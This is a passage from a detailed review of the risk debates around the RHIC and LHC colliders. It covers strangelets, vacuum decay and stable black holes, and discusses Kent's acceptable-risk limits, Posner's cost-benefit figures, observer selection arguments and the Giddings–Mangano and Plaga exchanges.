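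Kent was more hesitant about the objection that people do not live to maximise their life expectancy. Many people enjoy dangerous pastimes, and perhaps humanity should also refuse to let very small risks spoil its existence. He called this arguable, but kept to counting lives because more people agree on their value than on any other possible basis for policy.

Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven took up an objection that compares the collider with natural dangers. An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 10^8 years. Allowing for some chance that humanity would survive, the risk of extinction is between 10^-8 and 10^-9 a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 10^-9 a year, or in a stricter version, very far below. Kent knew thoughtful people who found this reasonable, but he agreed with those who found it irrational. He argued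 that everyone alive today will almost certainly be dead within 120 years, yet nobody would forgive an industry for killing 10,000 people a year because natural deaths far outnumbered the extra ones. He also pointed out that asteroids are not wholly unavoidable, since people were already looking into ways to deflect them.

Even if one accepts the test, RHIC's bounds do not clearly pass it. The main supernova bound of 2 × 10^-9 a year is twice the limit, and the bound for slow destruction is 200 times the limit.

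### Posner's calculation

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, weighed the benefits against the risk in dollars in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, gives the figures in a critical review. Posner counted six billion deaths and doubled them to allow for future lives, a far smaller allowance than Kent's factor of ten million. At $50,000 a life, the loss comes to $600 trillion. He put the probability at 10^-7 a year, so the expected loss is

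10^-7 × $600 trillion = $60 million a year.

Over ten years, discounted at 3% a year, this comes to about $500 million today. He valued the collider's benefits at $250 million a year, or about $2.1 billion on the same basis, and its costs at $1.7 billion. The collider is therefore worth about $400 million more than it costs if the risk is ignored, but about $100 million less once the risk is included, so society should not run it.

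The value of $50,000 is a hundredth of what economists might normally use. They infer a few million dollars per life from what people in rich countries pay to avoid small risks or accept for taking them. Posner reduced the value for risks below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore them. Parson replied that people often overestimate a small risk if it is unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, and the risk from a strangelet is surely all three. A conventional value would make the expected loss 40 to 100 times larger, or $20 billion to $50 billion. Even benefits of $1 billion a year, which Parson thought some might claim, would be worth only about $8.5 billion.

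The reduction also raises the number of lives that the collider's $400 million net benefit is worth, from 80 at $5 million each to 8,000 at $50,000 each. Kent had guessed that most people would accept fewer than ten or so. Much of the difference between the two men's views therefore comes from this reduction.

Posner's probability is even less secure. According to Parson, Posner interpolated between the two teams' figures, and 10^-7 is the simple average of Brookhaven's 1 in 5 million a year and CERN's 1 in 500 million. Parson thinks Brookhaven later raised its figure to 1 in 500,000, but that was the earlier figure, which the revision lowered. Both teams' figures are upper bounds on the risk, but Posner treated their average as an estimate. His conclusion would reverse if he used the CERN figure alone, which reduces the expected loss from $500 million to $10 million, or Brookhaven's strongest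 bound, which reduces it to $10,000.

Posner also proposed dividing what society spends on avoiding a risk by the loss it would cause, which gives the probability at which that spending would be about right. He thought society was spending nothing on strangelets. Parson put the spending at $1 million a year, counting the reviews and the delay, which gives a probability of 1 in 600 million. That is 60 times lower than Posner's own estimate of the risk, so by his rule society should spend more. Parson objected that money helps only if there is something to spend it on, and the only evident way to reduce this risk is to stop or restrict the research.

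The physicist Gary Feldman rejected the whole exercise in an e-mail to The Harvard Crimson, writing that "risk-benefit analysis is only useful if the risk is non-zero". He may well be right that the risk is zero, but someone who is not completely certain of the physics still has to act on some probability, even if the laws of nature already determine the outcome.

In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001), Calogero, a physicist in Rome, distinguished two kinds of probability. A probability that stable, negatively charged strangelets can exist only expresses our ignorance, which further research could remove. If they can exist, whether a particular run produces one is a matter of quantum chance, however much we know. Calogero wanted the reviewers to attach numbers to both kinds where they could. Like Kent, he doubted that the probabilities could simply be multiplied,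 because an unforeseen feature of how hundreds of quarks behave together could raise several of them at once.

### Who should set the limit

Calogero and Kent agreed that the physicists who reviewed the experiments should not also decide how much risk was acceptable. Calogero believed the reviewers had acted in good faith but had thought too much about public relations, sometimes at the expense of candour. He proposed that one group of experts, the blue team, try to assess the danger objectively, while a red team made a genuine effort to prove the experiment dangerous. The blue team could then answer that the red team's case needed too many far-fetched assumptions. The decision-makers would hear the whole debate, and Calogero wanted more scientists and ordinary citizens to follow it.

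Kent wanted the limit to come from outside physics. He thought Brookhaven's criteria had come from theoretical physicists and administrators, who had neither expertise in risk nor a mandate from the public. He suggested agreeing on acceptable bounds before anyone proposed a particular experiment, then having experts with no stake in the experiment study whether it could meet them. He doubted that everyone could agree on a number.

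Parson doubted that a number could settle the matter. He expected that people with inputs as uncertain as Posner's would decide on other grounds and produce the calculation afterwards. He thought the real disagreement was about how much risk a society should accept for the sake of knowledge. People answer this question from deep moral and spiritual commitments, but they cannot answer it individually, because the research and the danger involve everyone. This criticism of Posner's dollar figures is fair, but it applies less to Kent's limit of 1.6 × 10^-10, which requires only a population count and the judgement that one death matters.

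### Why survival is weak evidence

All these arguments accepted the reviewers' calculated bounds. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, questioned the use of the Earth's survival as evidence. Suppose vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Nearly all planets would be gone, but any observer would be on one of the few that remained and would find a long record without disaster, just as we do.

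A toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) helps to put this observer selection effect into numbers. Let P be the probability that some past catastrophe occurred and Q the probability that humans would exist today in spite of it. If humans exist for certain when the catastrophe does not occur, then, given that we are here, the probability that it did occur is

PQ / (PQ + 1 − P).

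For P = 0.9 and Q = 0.01 this is about 8%, so survivors would think the catastrophe had been unlikely when it had a 90% chance of happening. If nobody could survive it, Q is zero and the result is zero for any value of P, so the survivors' record contains no information about P.

One way around the problem is to look at objects whose destruction would have left us unharmed. Tegmark and Bostrom noted that the planets from Mercury to Neptune have survived for 4.6 billion years. If one of them had become a black hole or a lump of strange matter, its gravity would still pull on its neighbours, so astronomers can tell that none has. Many stars are more than 10 billion years old, and they would capture black holes and strange matter more easily than planets do. The supernova bound of Dar and colleagues also counts distant stars, so the selection effect barely affects it. The exception would be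 a disaster that spreads from one body to the next.

This method fails for vacuum decay, because a bubble that expands at nearly the speed of light would reach us at practically the same moment as the sight of it. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date at which the Earth formed. Suppose that catastrophes sterilise any given region at a constant average rate of one per time τ. The chance that the region is still intact at time t after the Big Bang is then e^(−t/τ). Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t. Among planets that have observers on them, the formation dates follow

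f(t) × e^(−t/τ),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The time that observers need to evolve drops out, because it multiplies every date by the same factor.

If τ is short, most observers will live on planets that formed early. If τ is one billion years, for example, the exponential factor is about 60 times larger for a planet formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang than for one formed at 9.1 billion years, as the Earth was. The Earth's late formation would then be surprising. Using an astronomical estimate of f(t), Tegmark and Bostrom calculated how improbable such a late date would be for each τ, and ruled out the values that made it too improbable.

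| Confidence | Average time between catastrophes (τ) |
|---|---|
| 95% | more than 2.5 billion years |
| 99% | more than 1.6 billion years |
| 99.9% | more than 1.1 billion years |

They rounded the last row to a natural rate of at most one catastrophe in 10^9 years. Following the Brookhaven report, they assumed that nature produces dangerous events at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. Dividing by this factor gives an accelerator risk of at most 10^-12 a year, which they called "reassuringly small". The formula printed in the paper is missing a pair of brackets, but the result is correct. They thought that the estimate of planet formation might be off by about 20% and that cosmic-ray rates vary from place to place, but that neither would change the bound by much more than a factor of order one.

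Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that the central step was a mistake. If planets face a constant danger once they exist, a late planet is as likely to last 4.6 billion years as an early one, so the formation date gives no information about the danger. The factor e^(−t/τ) makes sense only if a catastrophe that strikes before a planet forms prevents it from forming. An asteroid cannot do this, and a black hole or strangelet that passed through the region long before the planet formed would probably have moved on.

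No planet, however, could form in a region that a bubble of vacuum decay had already swept. In the version of their paper dated 18 December 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in the first version. They rely on the formation date for vacuum decay, and on the ages of planets and stars for black holes and strangelets. Dividing the argument this way greatly weakens Kent's main objection.

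Kent's criticism of the 10^-12 figure is harder to answer. He wrote that on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, the risk from an accelerator is only 10 times lower than the natural risk, which would give a bound of 10^-10 a year. Anyone claiming 10^-12 would have to show that the probability of those assumptions being right is small compared with 10^-12, and nobody had done so. He also denied that 10^-12 was reassuring, since it is a thousand times his radiation limit.

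Ord and colleagues later quoted the figure correctly, as less than 10^-12 a year. They warned that it depends on the Brookhaven analysis, the model of planet formation and the reasoning about observers. But they described the flaw as corrected and did not discuss Kent's objection to the factor of 1,000.

### Whether physics can reach the limits

The table compares the bounds with Kent's limits, all converted to risk per year. One expected death over RHIC's ten-year run corresponds to a risk of 1.6 × 10^-11 a year. "Met" means only that the bound is below the limit, whereas Kent asked for it to be well below.

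| Bound | Risk per year | One expected death (1.6 × 10^-11) | Radiation policy (10^-15) | Future lives (10^-22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangelets, weakest lunar | 10^-6 | 60,000 times too high | 10^9 times too high | 10^16 times too high |
| Strangelets, supernovae | 2 × 10^-9 | 120 times too high | 2 × 10^6 times too high | 2 × 10^13 times too high |
| Strangelets, strongest lunar | 2 × 10^-12 | met | 2,000 times too high | 2 × 10^10 times too high |
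| Accelerators, Tegmark and Bostrom | 10^-12 | met | 1,000 times too high | 10^10 times too high |
| Vacuum decay, gold nuclei | 2 × 10^-27 | met | met | met |

The Moon's record includes too few collisions to show that the strangelet risk is no more than 10^-14. For 2 × 10^11 collisions over ten years, that would require 2 × 10^25 comparable collisions in nature. The strongest lunar bound is based on 10^22, and even that number depends on treating low-energy iron collisions as equivalent to gold collisions.

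The bound for vacuum decay is based on collisions throughout the observable universe, and it is below even the strictest limit. This remains true after accounting for the selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom put the universe's age at 13.7 billion years, so a limit of one catastrophe per 1.1 billion years allows about 12 in our past, where the original argument allowed about one. This weakens the bound by a factor of about 12, and the missing mass term weakens it by another factor of thirty or so. The bound is then about 7 × 10^-25 a year, still less than a hundredth of 10^-22.

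However, this number assumes that the physics behind it is right. Anyone who uses such a calculation to claim a risk below 10^-22 must also believe that the chance of a fatal error in it is about that small. Physicists have not made anything like 10^22 arguments of this kind, or even 10^15, so they cannot establish such a low error rate by counting failures.

Jaffe and colleagues avoided the problem by giving no probability for their theoretical case, which they said "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. If the laws they relied on hold and they applied them correctly, the risk is zero, which would meet any limit. Kent did not examine whether this case was sufficient. He accepted that theory and observation together might make a stronger case than either could alone, but warned against treating them as independent, because the observational bounds also depend on theory. CERN still had several years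 to work on a combined case before its own collider started.

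## CERN's case that the collisions are safe, 2001–2008

The Brookhaven review of 1999 had ruled out black holes under ordinary gravity. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future would reach the energy needed to produce them. In 2001, two separate teams of theorists showed that the LHC, which CERN was already building, might produce black holes if space had extra dimensions of the right kind. One of the teams, Dimopoulos and Landsberg, predicted up to about one black hole per second.

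Many physicists hoped this was true, because it would let them study quantum gravity in a laboratory. But the possibility also removed the simplest reason not to worry about black holes. In its 2003 report, CERN's LHC Safety Study Group relied instead on Hawking radiation, which nobody had yet observed, to evaporate any black hole before it could do harm. The group found no basis for any conceivable threat.

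Ellis and colleagues reviewed the case again in 2008, shortly before the machine started. They still expected black holes to evaporate, but they added an argument from the survival of stars that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate. Mangano, who co-wrote the review, had made this argument with Giddings in a much longer study. The case for safety had changed twice in nine years. The conclusion may have been right all along, but the 1999 assurance was firmer than the physics behind it justified.

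### Counting cosmic rays

Ellis and colleagues began by asking how often nature has already done the experiment. About 5 × 10^-14 cosmic rays with the energy needed to match an LHC collision, 10^17 eV or more, strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface measures about 5 × 10^18 square centimetres, and its age of 4.5 billion years is 1.4 × 10^17 seconds. The number of hits so far is therefore

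5 × 10^-14 × 5 × 10^18 × 1.4 × 10^17 ≈ 3.5 × 10^22.

At its design intensity, the LHC would produce about a billion proton collisions per second in each of its two main detectors, for some ten million seconds a year. Over about ten years, that comes to 10^17 collisions per detector. Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of more than 100,000 such LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area. For all the stars in the visible universe, Ellis and colleagues estimated the equivalent of 10^31 programmes.

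These figures assume that the cosmic rays are protons. In a nucleus with A nucleons, each nucleon carries 1/A of the energy, so the nucleus needs A times as much energy to match the LHC. The number of cosmic rays above a given energy falls roughly as the square of that energy, so there are A² times fewer suitable nuclei. Each brings A nucleons, so the number of collisions falls by a factor of A. If every cosmic ray were an iron nucleus (A = 56), the Earth would still have experienced as many collisions as a few thousand LHC programmes would produce.

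This is enough to rule out vacuum decay. It also addresses the danger from magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, which in some theories could break up protons. The 2003 group had calculated that a monopole would destroy only about a microgram of matter on its way through the Earth. Ellis and colleagues added that monopoles interact so strongly with matter that the Earth would have stopped any that cosmic rays had made, and the Earth has not been harmed.

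The count of cosmic-ray collisions is much less useful for black holes, because any made by cosmic rays would move so fast that they might pass straight through the Earth. Unless the Earth can stop these fast black holes, its survival isn't evidence that the slower ones the collider might make are safe.

### Black holes that do not evaporate

Giddings and Mangano first examined how far Hawking's result can be trusted. They acknowledged that his original calculation uses waves of such high frequency that the theory behind it should no longer apply. But other physicists have reached the same result by methods that avoid this problem. One method combines the conservation of energy with a known quantum effect in curved space. Other calculations change the assumed physics at very short distances and still predict the radiation. The equations also predict similar radiation in fluids where sound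 cannot escape from a certain region, much as light cannot escape from a black hole. Giddings and Mangano quoted the abstract of a talk on these fluid models: "despite the shaky derivation, the effect is almost certainly right".

They also argued more generally that a black hole made from quarks and gluons can turn back into them, since no conservation law prevents it. They considered these arguments very strong, but in the rest of their paper they assumed that these arguments were all wrong and that black holes are stable.

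Most black holes made at the LHC would come from collisions between quarks, which are electrically charged, so the black holes would often be charged too. A charged object moving through matter loses energy through long-range electric forces, and the loss hardly depends on what the object is. Giddings and Mangano could therefore scale up the measured losses of muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. In rock, a black hole with one unit of charge would lose about 60 MeV per centimetre at its fastest and about 11 MeV per centimetre after it slowed. The Earth would stop such black holes up to a mass of about 7 TeV, and the Sun, with its dense core, would stop them up to masses well beyond 100 TeV. Cosmic rays have struck both for billions of years without destroying them, so stable charged black holes must be harmless.

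This argument would not apply to a black hole that lost its charge, which could happen through the Schwinger mechanism. The electric field near a very small charged object is strong enough to create pairs of particles, and the black hole can absorb the one with the opposite charge. This mechanism follows from much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so a black hole that did not evaporate would probably keep its charge too. Ellis and colleagues noted that, in that case, even a black hole that started out neutral would become positively charged, because it would absorb protons more readily than the much lighter electrons.

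Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which the Schwinger mechanism works and Hawking radiation does not. But they could not strictly rule one out, because the Schwinger mechanism operates outside the edge of the black hole while Hawking radiation involves the edge itself. They therefore considered the worst case, a black hole that is both stable and neutral. It would interact with matter only through gravity, and would typically have to travel about three million kilometres through matter as dense as the Earth before it slowed down, so neither the Earth nor the Sun would reliably stop one made by a cosmic ray.

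### How fast a black hole would grow

Suppose now that the LHC makes such a black hole slowly enough for the Earth to trap it. Its mass M increases at the rate

dM/dt = π r² ρ v,

where ρ is the density of the surrounding matter, v is the speed at which the black hole and the matter move relative to each other, and r is the capture radius, the distance within which the black hole can pull matter in for good. The capture radius is much larger than the black hole. Even in eleven dimensions, where it is smallest, it starts at about 3 × 10^-14 cm, several hundred times the radius of the black hole itself.

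At first, electric forces oppose the black hole's gravity. These forces hold a nucleus in solid matter in place like springs, and the black hole captures the nucleus only if its gravity is stronger than they are all the way in. Under this condition, the capture radius grows very slowly, as M^(1/(D−1)), where D is again the number of dimensions of space and time.

Once the capture radius exceeds the size of an atom, about one ångström (Å, 10^-8 cm), whole atoms fall in. Giddings and Mangano then treated the Earth's interior as a fluid that flows freely towards the black hole, limited only by its compressibility. In this regime, which physicists call Bondi accretion, the relevant speed is the speed of sound, and under ordinary four-dimensional gravity the capture radius is proportional to the mass. The growth rate is then proportional to M². A black hole that is twice as heavy takes half as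 long to reach any much larger size, so nearly all the time passes at the start. With Giddings and Mangano's values for the Earth, the time needed is roughly

t ≈ 6 × 10^11 years × (1 Å / r₀),

where r₀ is the capture radius at which four-dimensional growth begins.

The outcome therefore depends on the crossover radius, the distance beyond which the extra dimensions no longer matter and gravity follows Newton's inverse-square law. A black hole can grow quickly while its capture radius is below the crossover radius, but its growth slows after that. With more extra dimensions, each must be smaller, and so is the crossover radius. If gravity becomes strong at 1 TeV, the crossover radius is about 200 Å in seven dimensions but only about 0.5 Å in eight, which is smaller than an atom.

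In the case of five dimensions, theorists must also assume that space is strongly curved, or "warped", along the extra dimension, because a single extra dimension of the simple kind would be large enough for astronomers to have noticed it. Giddings and Mangano used the largest crossover radius they thought experiments allowed, about 0.2 mm.

| Dimensions of space and time | Shortest growth time in the Earth | Dense star used as a check | Time to consume that star |
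|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (warped, largest crossover radius) | a few hundred thousand years | white dwarf | a few thousand years |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | white dwarf | a few thousand years |
| 7 | 6 billion years or more | white dwarf | at most 80 million years |
| 8 to 11 | more than 100 billion years | neutron star | at most about 10 million years |

The times for the Earth are lower limits, and the real times could be much longer, because Giddings and Mangano assumed that a captured nucleus is always absorbed whole, that electric repulsion never slows the process, and that rock offers no resistance. In seven dimensions, the calculated times rise with the energy at which gravity becomes strong, from 6 billion years at 1 TeV to 94 billion at 5 TeV.

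The capture radius could reach the size of an atom in little more than an hour in six dimensions, but would take some 300 billion years in eight or more. The black hole would then weigh about 100,000 tonnes and absorb matter at a rate equivalent to 300 kilowatts, which is negligible for a planet. The Sun will burn for only about another five billion years, so black holes in seven or more dimensions pose no danger within the Earth's natural lifetime. Those in five or six dimensions could, and Giddings and Mangano conceded that the times for these cases were "too short to provide comfortable constraints".

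### White dwarfs and neutron stars

These cases required an object dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole. A white dwarf is the remnant of a star that has used up its fuel, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. A black hole passing through the centre of a white dwarf with the Sun's mass meets about 1.3 × 10^16 grams of matter per square centimetre of its path, roughly two million times the 7 × 10^9 or so it meets passing through the Earth.

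Even if nothing pushes against it, the black hole slows down because it absorbs matter that is nearly at rest, which increases its mass but not its momentum. Giddings and Mangano calculated how much matter the heaviest black hole that the LHC could make, 14 TeV, must pass through before it stops. The amount is 0.7 × 10^15 grams per square centimetre in five dimensions and 6.5 × 10^15 in six, and a white dwarf with the Sun's mass has enough matter for both. In seven dimensions, it is 20 × 10^15, which requires a white dwarf about 10 per cent heavier than the Sun. In eight or more, even the heaviest white dwarfs may not stop the black hole.

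Cosmic rays must also reach the star with enough energy. A magnetic field bends their paths and makes them lose energy as radiation, so Giddings and Mangano looked for white dwarfs with weak fields, below a few hundred thousand gauss. They listed eight, with masses from about 0.97 to 1.25 times that of the Sun and ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. One of them, WD1236-495, has 1.1 solar masses and is at least a billion years old.

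To estimate how many black holes such a star would have collected, they assumed that all cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which produce far fewer black holes than protons do. They also counted only those that arrived steeply enough to cross enough matter. The estimate was still more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years in each case from five to seven dimensions. With even more pessimistic assumptions about how much of the collision energy goes into the black hole, the estimate was more than 100 in 50 million years.

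A black hole would grow much faster inside a white dwarf than inside the Earth because the star is much denser. Giddings and Mangano found that the four-dimensional phase of growth, which usually takes longest, would pass about 19,000 times faster in a white dwarf. For white dwarfs, they reversed their approach and assumed the slowest plausible growth. Any black hole able to consume the Earth in less than five billion years would have consumed old white dwarfs long ago, but astronomers still observe them.

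They then stated the result in terms of the crossover radius, so that it also covers warped space. If the radius is below about 200 Å, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to damage the Earth. If it is above about 15 Å, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs within about five million years, and because older white dwarfs exist, such black holes cannot. These ranges overlap between 15 and 200 Å, so at least one of the arguments applies at every radius. The overlap also leaves some room for error. Under a deliberately unrealistic assumption about growth in warped space, the 15 Å limit rises to only 30 Å.

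Neutron stars provide a further check. They are dense enough to stop a black hole almost immediately, in any number of dimensions, but their magnetic fields keep out most of the cosmic rays needed to make one. Giddings and Mangano avoided this problem by considering neutron stars with a companion star. Cosmic rays hitting the companion could make neutral black holes, which would pass through the magnetic field. If a tenth of the cosmic rays were protons, a typical pair a billion years old would have sent about ten of the heaviest black holes into the neutron star, and more of the lighter ones. High-energy neutrinos would make many more, but nobody had yet measured their numbers. This check would fail if nearly all the most energetic cosmic rays were heavy nuclei and the neutrinos were absent or did not react as expected. The safety case for eight or more dimensions would then still rest on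 the black holes' growth time of over 100 billion years.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but never tried to give a probability, as Ord and colleagues point out.

### Strangelets and Brookhaven's data

The supernova bound of Dar and colleagues was only about one in a thousand for the LHC's lead collisions. By 2008, Brookhaven's collider had run for eight years, and Ellis and colleagues used its measurements to argue that the LHC was even less likely to make strangelets than Brookhaven's was.

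When two heavy nuclei collide, they briefly form a fireball. At Brookhaven, the numbers of each kind of particle produced agreed closely with a simple model in which they all emerge from a hot gas at a single temperature. This thermal model even worked for the Omega, a rare particle made of three strange quarks. The temperature was about 165 MeV, or well over a trillion degrees. Nuclei are held together by only a few MeV per particle, and the same should be true of strangelets. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of a strangelet forming in that heat to the chance of making an ice cube in a furnace.

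The model gives a number for this. Each further nucleon in a nucleus reduces the yield by the factor

exp[−(m − μ)/T],

where m is the mass of a nucleon (938 MeV), T is the temperature, and μ is a quantity that increases with the surplus of matter over antimatter in the fireball. At the LHC, μ should be close to zero, because the same surplus is spread over a larger volume. The factor is then about 1/300. For a nucleus of ten nucleons, Ellis and colleagues obtained a yield 3 × 10^-25 times that of single nucleons. They expected about 10^10 sufficiently violent lead collisions over ten years, each producing a few hundred nucleons, and put the chance of making even one ordinary ten-nucleon nucleus in this way at 10^-13.

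They seem to have applied the factor ten times, although going from one nucleon to ten takes only nine steps. With nine, the chance is about 10^-10. If every such nucleus were a deadly strangelet, there would be about 0.65 expected deaths, which is below one but not "well below" it, the standard Kent had asked for. However, the calculation is for ordinary nuclei. A strangelet should be much harder to make, and to be dangerous it would also have to be long-lived and negatively charged. Theorists who thought strangelets might be stable did not expect stability below about ten nucleons, and at twenty nucleons the yield falls to roughly 10^-49.

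The calculation extends the model far beyond the much lighter nuclei for which experiments had confirmed the steady reduction. Direct searches gave weaker evidence. One at Brookhaven set a limit of less than one strangelet per million head-on gold collisions, for strangelets that live longer than a tenth of a nanosecond and weigh more than 30 GeV. By itself, this limit would allow up to 10,000 of them in 10^10 collisions. Confidence therefore depends on the model and its good record with the particles that detectors can count.

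Ellis and colleagues also considered two ways of making strangelets that do not fit the thermal picture. In the first, particles close to each other merge late in the collision. Estimates for this agreed with the thermal ones, and the light nuclei seen at Brookhaven showed nothing unusual. In the second, the fireball slowly cools by giving off strange antiquarks, leaving a lump rich in strange quarks. That would require a long-lived fireball with a large surplus of matter, but the real one flies apart within about 10^-23 seconds and has only a small surplus.

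The data also supported the assumptions behind the lunar bound. Brookhaven had since collided copper nuclei, which are close in mass to the iron on the Moon, and the thermal model that fitted the gold results fitted these too. The particles' speeds were spread at least as widely as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed for strangelets. This made the "bizarre" distribution that would invalidate the lunar bound less likely, although nobody could measure the speeds of strangelets.

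### A second analysis, and Rössler's claim

Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker (2008), in *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC*, tried to rule out every disaster scenario by sorting black holes by how much they radiate. If a black hole radiates strongly, as most theorists expect, it loses mass at least 10^30 times faster than it can gain it. A black hole that does not radiate at all cannot lose its charge, which they estimated to average at least 0.16 of an electron's, four times the charge required for the Sun to stop it.

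A black hole might also radiate, but less than it absorbs. If the particles it emits have less energy than the mass of an electron, it cannot lose its charge, because no charged particle is lighter than an electron. If they have more, it must emit them so rarely that it stays charged for much of the time. In both cases, the Earth or the Sun would have stopped any such black holes made by cosmic rays. Koch and colleagues used white dwarfs to address the remaining case, a black hole that loses its charge but otherwise does not radiate. They used two different rules for its growth, one based on its size and the other on the strong force that binds quarks together, and found that white dwarfs rule out a danger under both.

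The paper describes its argument as independent but acknowledges taking parts of it from Giddings and Mangano, and it thanks Mangano for his comments. It is a useful check on the reasoning, but it adds little new evidence for the case that matters most because it relies on the same white dwarfs.

Otto Rössler, a biochemist at the University of Tübingen known for his work on chaos theory, raised a more basic objection in 2008. He proposed a new reading of the Schwarzschild solution, general relativity's description of the simplest kind of black hole. He said it implied that black holes neither evaporate nor carry a charge, and that one made at the LHC could grow exponentially and consume the Earth within years. Hermann Nicolai, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, and his colleague Domenico Giulini replied that Rössler had misunderstood the theory, that his argument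 was self-contradictory, and that it had no logical connection to the physics of the LHC. A committee representing German particle physicists also publicly rejected the argument. Even if Rössler were right about evaporation and charge, black holes made at the LHC would be the stable, neutral kind that Giddings and Mangano had already considered, and the survival of white dwarfs would still be evidence against the danger he described.

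### Plaga's slowly radiating black holes

In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga made a more serious attempt to find a gap in the safety argument. He accepted Giddings and Mangano's technical results but noted that they had considered only two possibilities, that black holes evaporate at once or that they never radiate. He proposed a third, in which a black hole at first radiates too weakly to evaporate, then grows until it radiates strongly enough to do damage.

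He based this on a model that Casadio and Harms had published in 2002. In the usual theory, the power that a black hole radiates falls with the square of its mass. In their model, this holds only above a certain critical mass M_c. Below it, the power rises with the mass:

P = kM / M_c³,

where k is about 3.6 × 10^32 if masses are in kilograms and power is in watts. The two formulas agree at M = M_c.

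As an example, Plaga assumed a single warped extra dimension with a scale of 10^-7 m and a critical mass of 190,000 kg. A newly made black hole would then last about two seconds. Once trapped, it could grow to one kilogram in just over two milliseconds. By then, it would be radiating about 5 × 10^16 watts, equivalent to the energy of a large hydrogen bomb every second and about a third of the power that the Earth receives from the Sun. The pressure of this radiation would hold back the surrounding matter, so the black hole would take in only as much as it gave off and stop growing. It would keep radiating at this rate for longer than the Sun will exist. If this happened near the surface, it could first destroy CERN and its surroundings.

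Such a black hole would not consume a white dwarf either. Plaga calculated that it would heat the star at about one ten-thousandth of the rate at which the star was already losing heat, so astronomers would not notice it. He concluded that the white dwarf argument could not rule out this case.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied within weeks that Plaga's figure for the radiated power was too high by a factor of 10^23. In the usual theory, the power depends on the black hole's radius, and for the radius Plaga had assumed, about 10^-5 cm, it is 10^-7 watts. They traced his much larger figure to a formula valid only when gravity is four-dimensional. Under that kind of gravity, black holes of the masses he considered would have radii between 10^-25 and 10^-20 cm and would be extremely hot. Plaga had combined the large radius of one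 theory with the high temperature of the other. They also objected that his scenario was based on suppressed radiation but produced far more radiation than usual.

Plaga answered that they had simply insisted on the standard theory. He said he had used the four-dimensional formula only to set the strength of the radiation at the critical mass, as Casadio and Harms had done. This is true, but his result still depends on the critical mass chosen. For an extra dimension of the size he assumed, he allowed it to be anything from about half a kilogram to 4 × 10^20 kg. At the lower end, his formula predicts that the black hole evaporates in less than 10^-16 seconds, long before it can grow. At the upper end, where the four-dimensional formula clearly applies, the radiation is negligible and the black hole keeps growing, so it is one of those ruled out by the evidence from white dwarfs. The danger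 arises only for values in between, where Plaga himself said that the behaviour of black holes was not well understood.

White dwarfs may also be better evidence than Plaga suggested. His comparison assumes one black hole per star. Giddings and Mangano's main estimate for five dimensions is several thousand black holes per million years, even if all cosmic rays were iron. At that rate, a billion-year-old star would have collected millions, and their combined heat would be hundreds of times greater than its normal cooling. Plaga suggested in a footnote that the black holes might merge and leave only a few, but said this needed further study.

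In early 2009, Casadio, Fabi and Harms, who had developed the model, argued against a catastrophe in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*. They solved the equations for growth and evaporation together, and in their calculations black holes from the LHC evaporated while still far below the critical mass. But they had used a low critical mass, based on an extra dimension with a scale of about a thousandth of a millimetre. Plaga replied that experiments allowed a scale of up to 44 thousandths of a millimetre, and that above about 15 thousandths the black hole would grow faster than it evaporated. His objection was reasonable, since Casadio and colleagues had introduced the smaller value only as an example.

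They had also noticed that the radius of a black hole in their model would suddenly shrink by 19 orders of magnitude at the critical mass, and they took this as a sign that physicists needed a better theory for that region. Giddings and Mangano had criticised essentially the same mismatch in Plaga's calculation. His scenario therefore depends on the part of the model that its creators trusted least. That is a good reason to think the scenario unlikely, though it does not prove that nothing similar could happen.

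Plaga had a second objection, which Giddings and Mangano did not address in their comment. To calculate whether white dwarfs stop black holes, they had assumed that a black hole must have a mass at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, below which their methods are unreliable. Plaga pointed out that lighter black holes might still form, and that if they interacted less with matter than expected, they could pass through a white dwarf as others pass through the Earth. He estimated that in six dimensions, interactions weaker by less than a factor of ten would be enough. This gap matters only if the black holes are also stable and neutral, but that is the one case in which the argument for the Earth's safety depends entirely on white dwarfs.

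He proposed that CERN raise the collision energy in steps of about a factor of two, check the data for signs of danger before each step, and set up the detectors to recognise long-lived black holes immediately. He did not ask it to abandon the LHC. In his example, a trapped black hole would reach full power within milliseconds, too quickly for anyone to react. The precautions could still help because most black holes would be too fast for the Earth to trap, so the detectors would probably record many harmless ones before a dangerous one stayed behind.

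## The chance that the safety argument is itself wrong, 2008–2010

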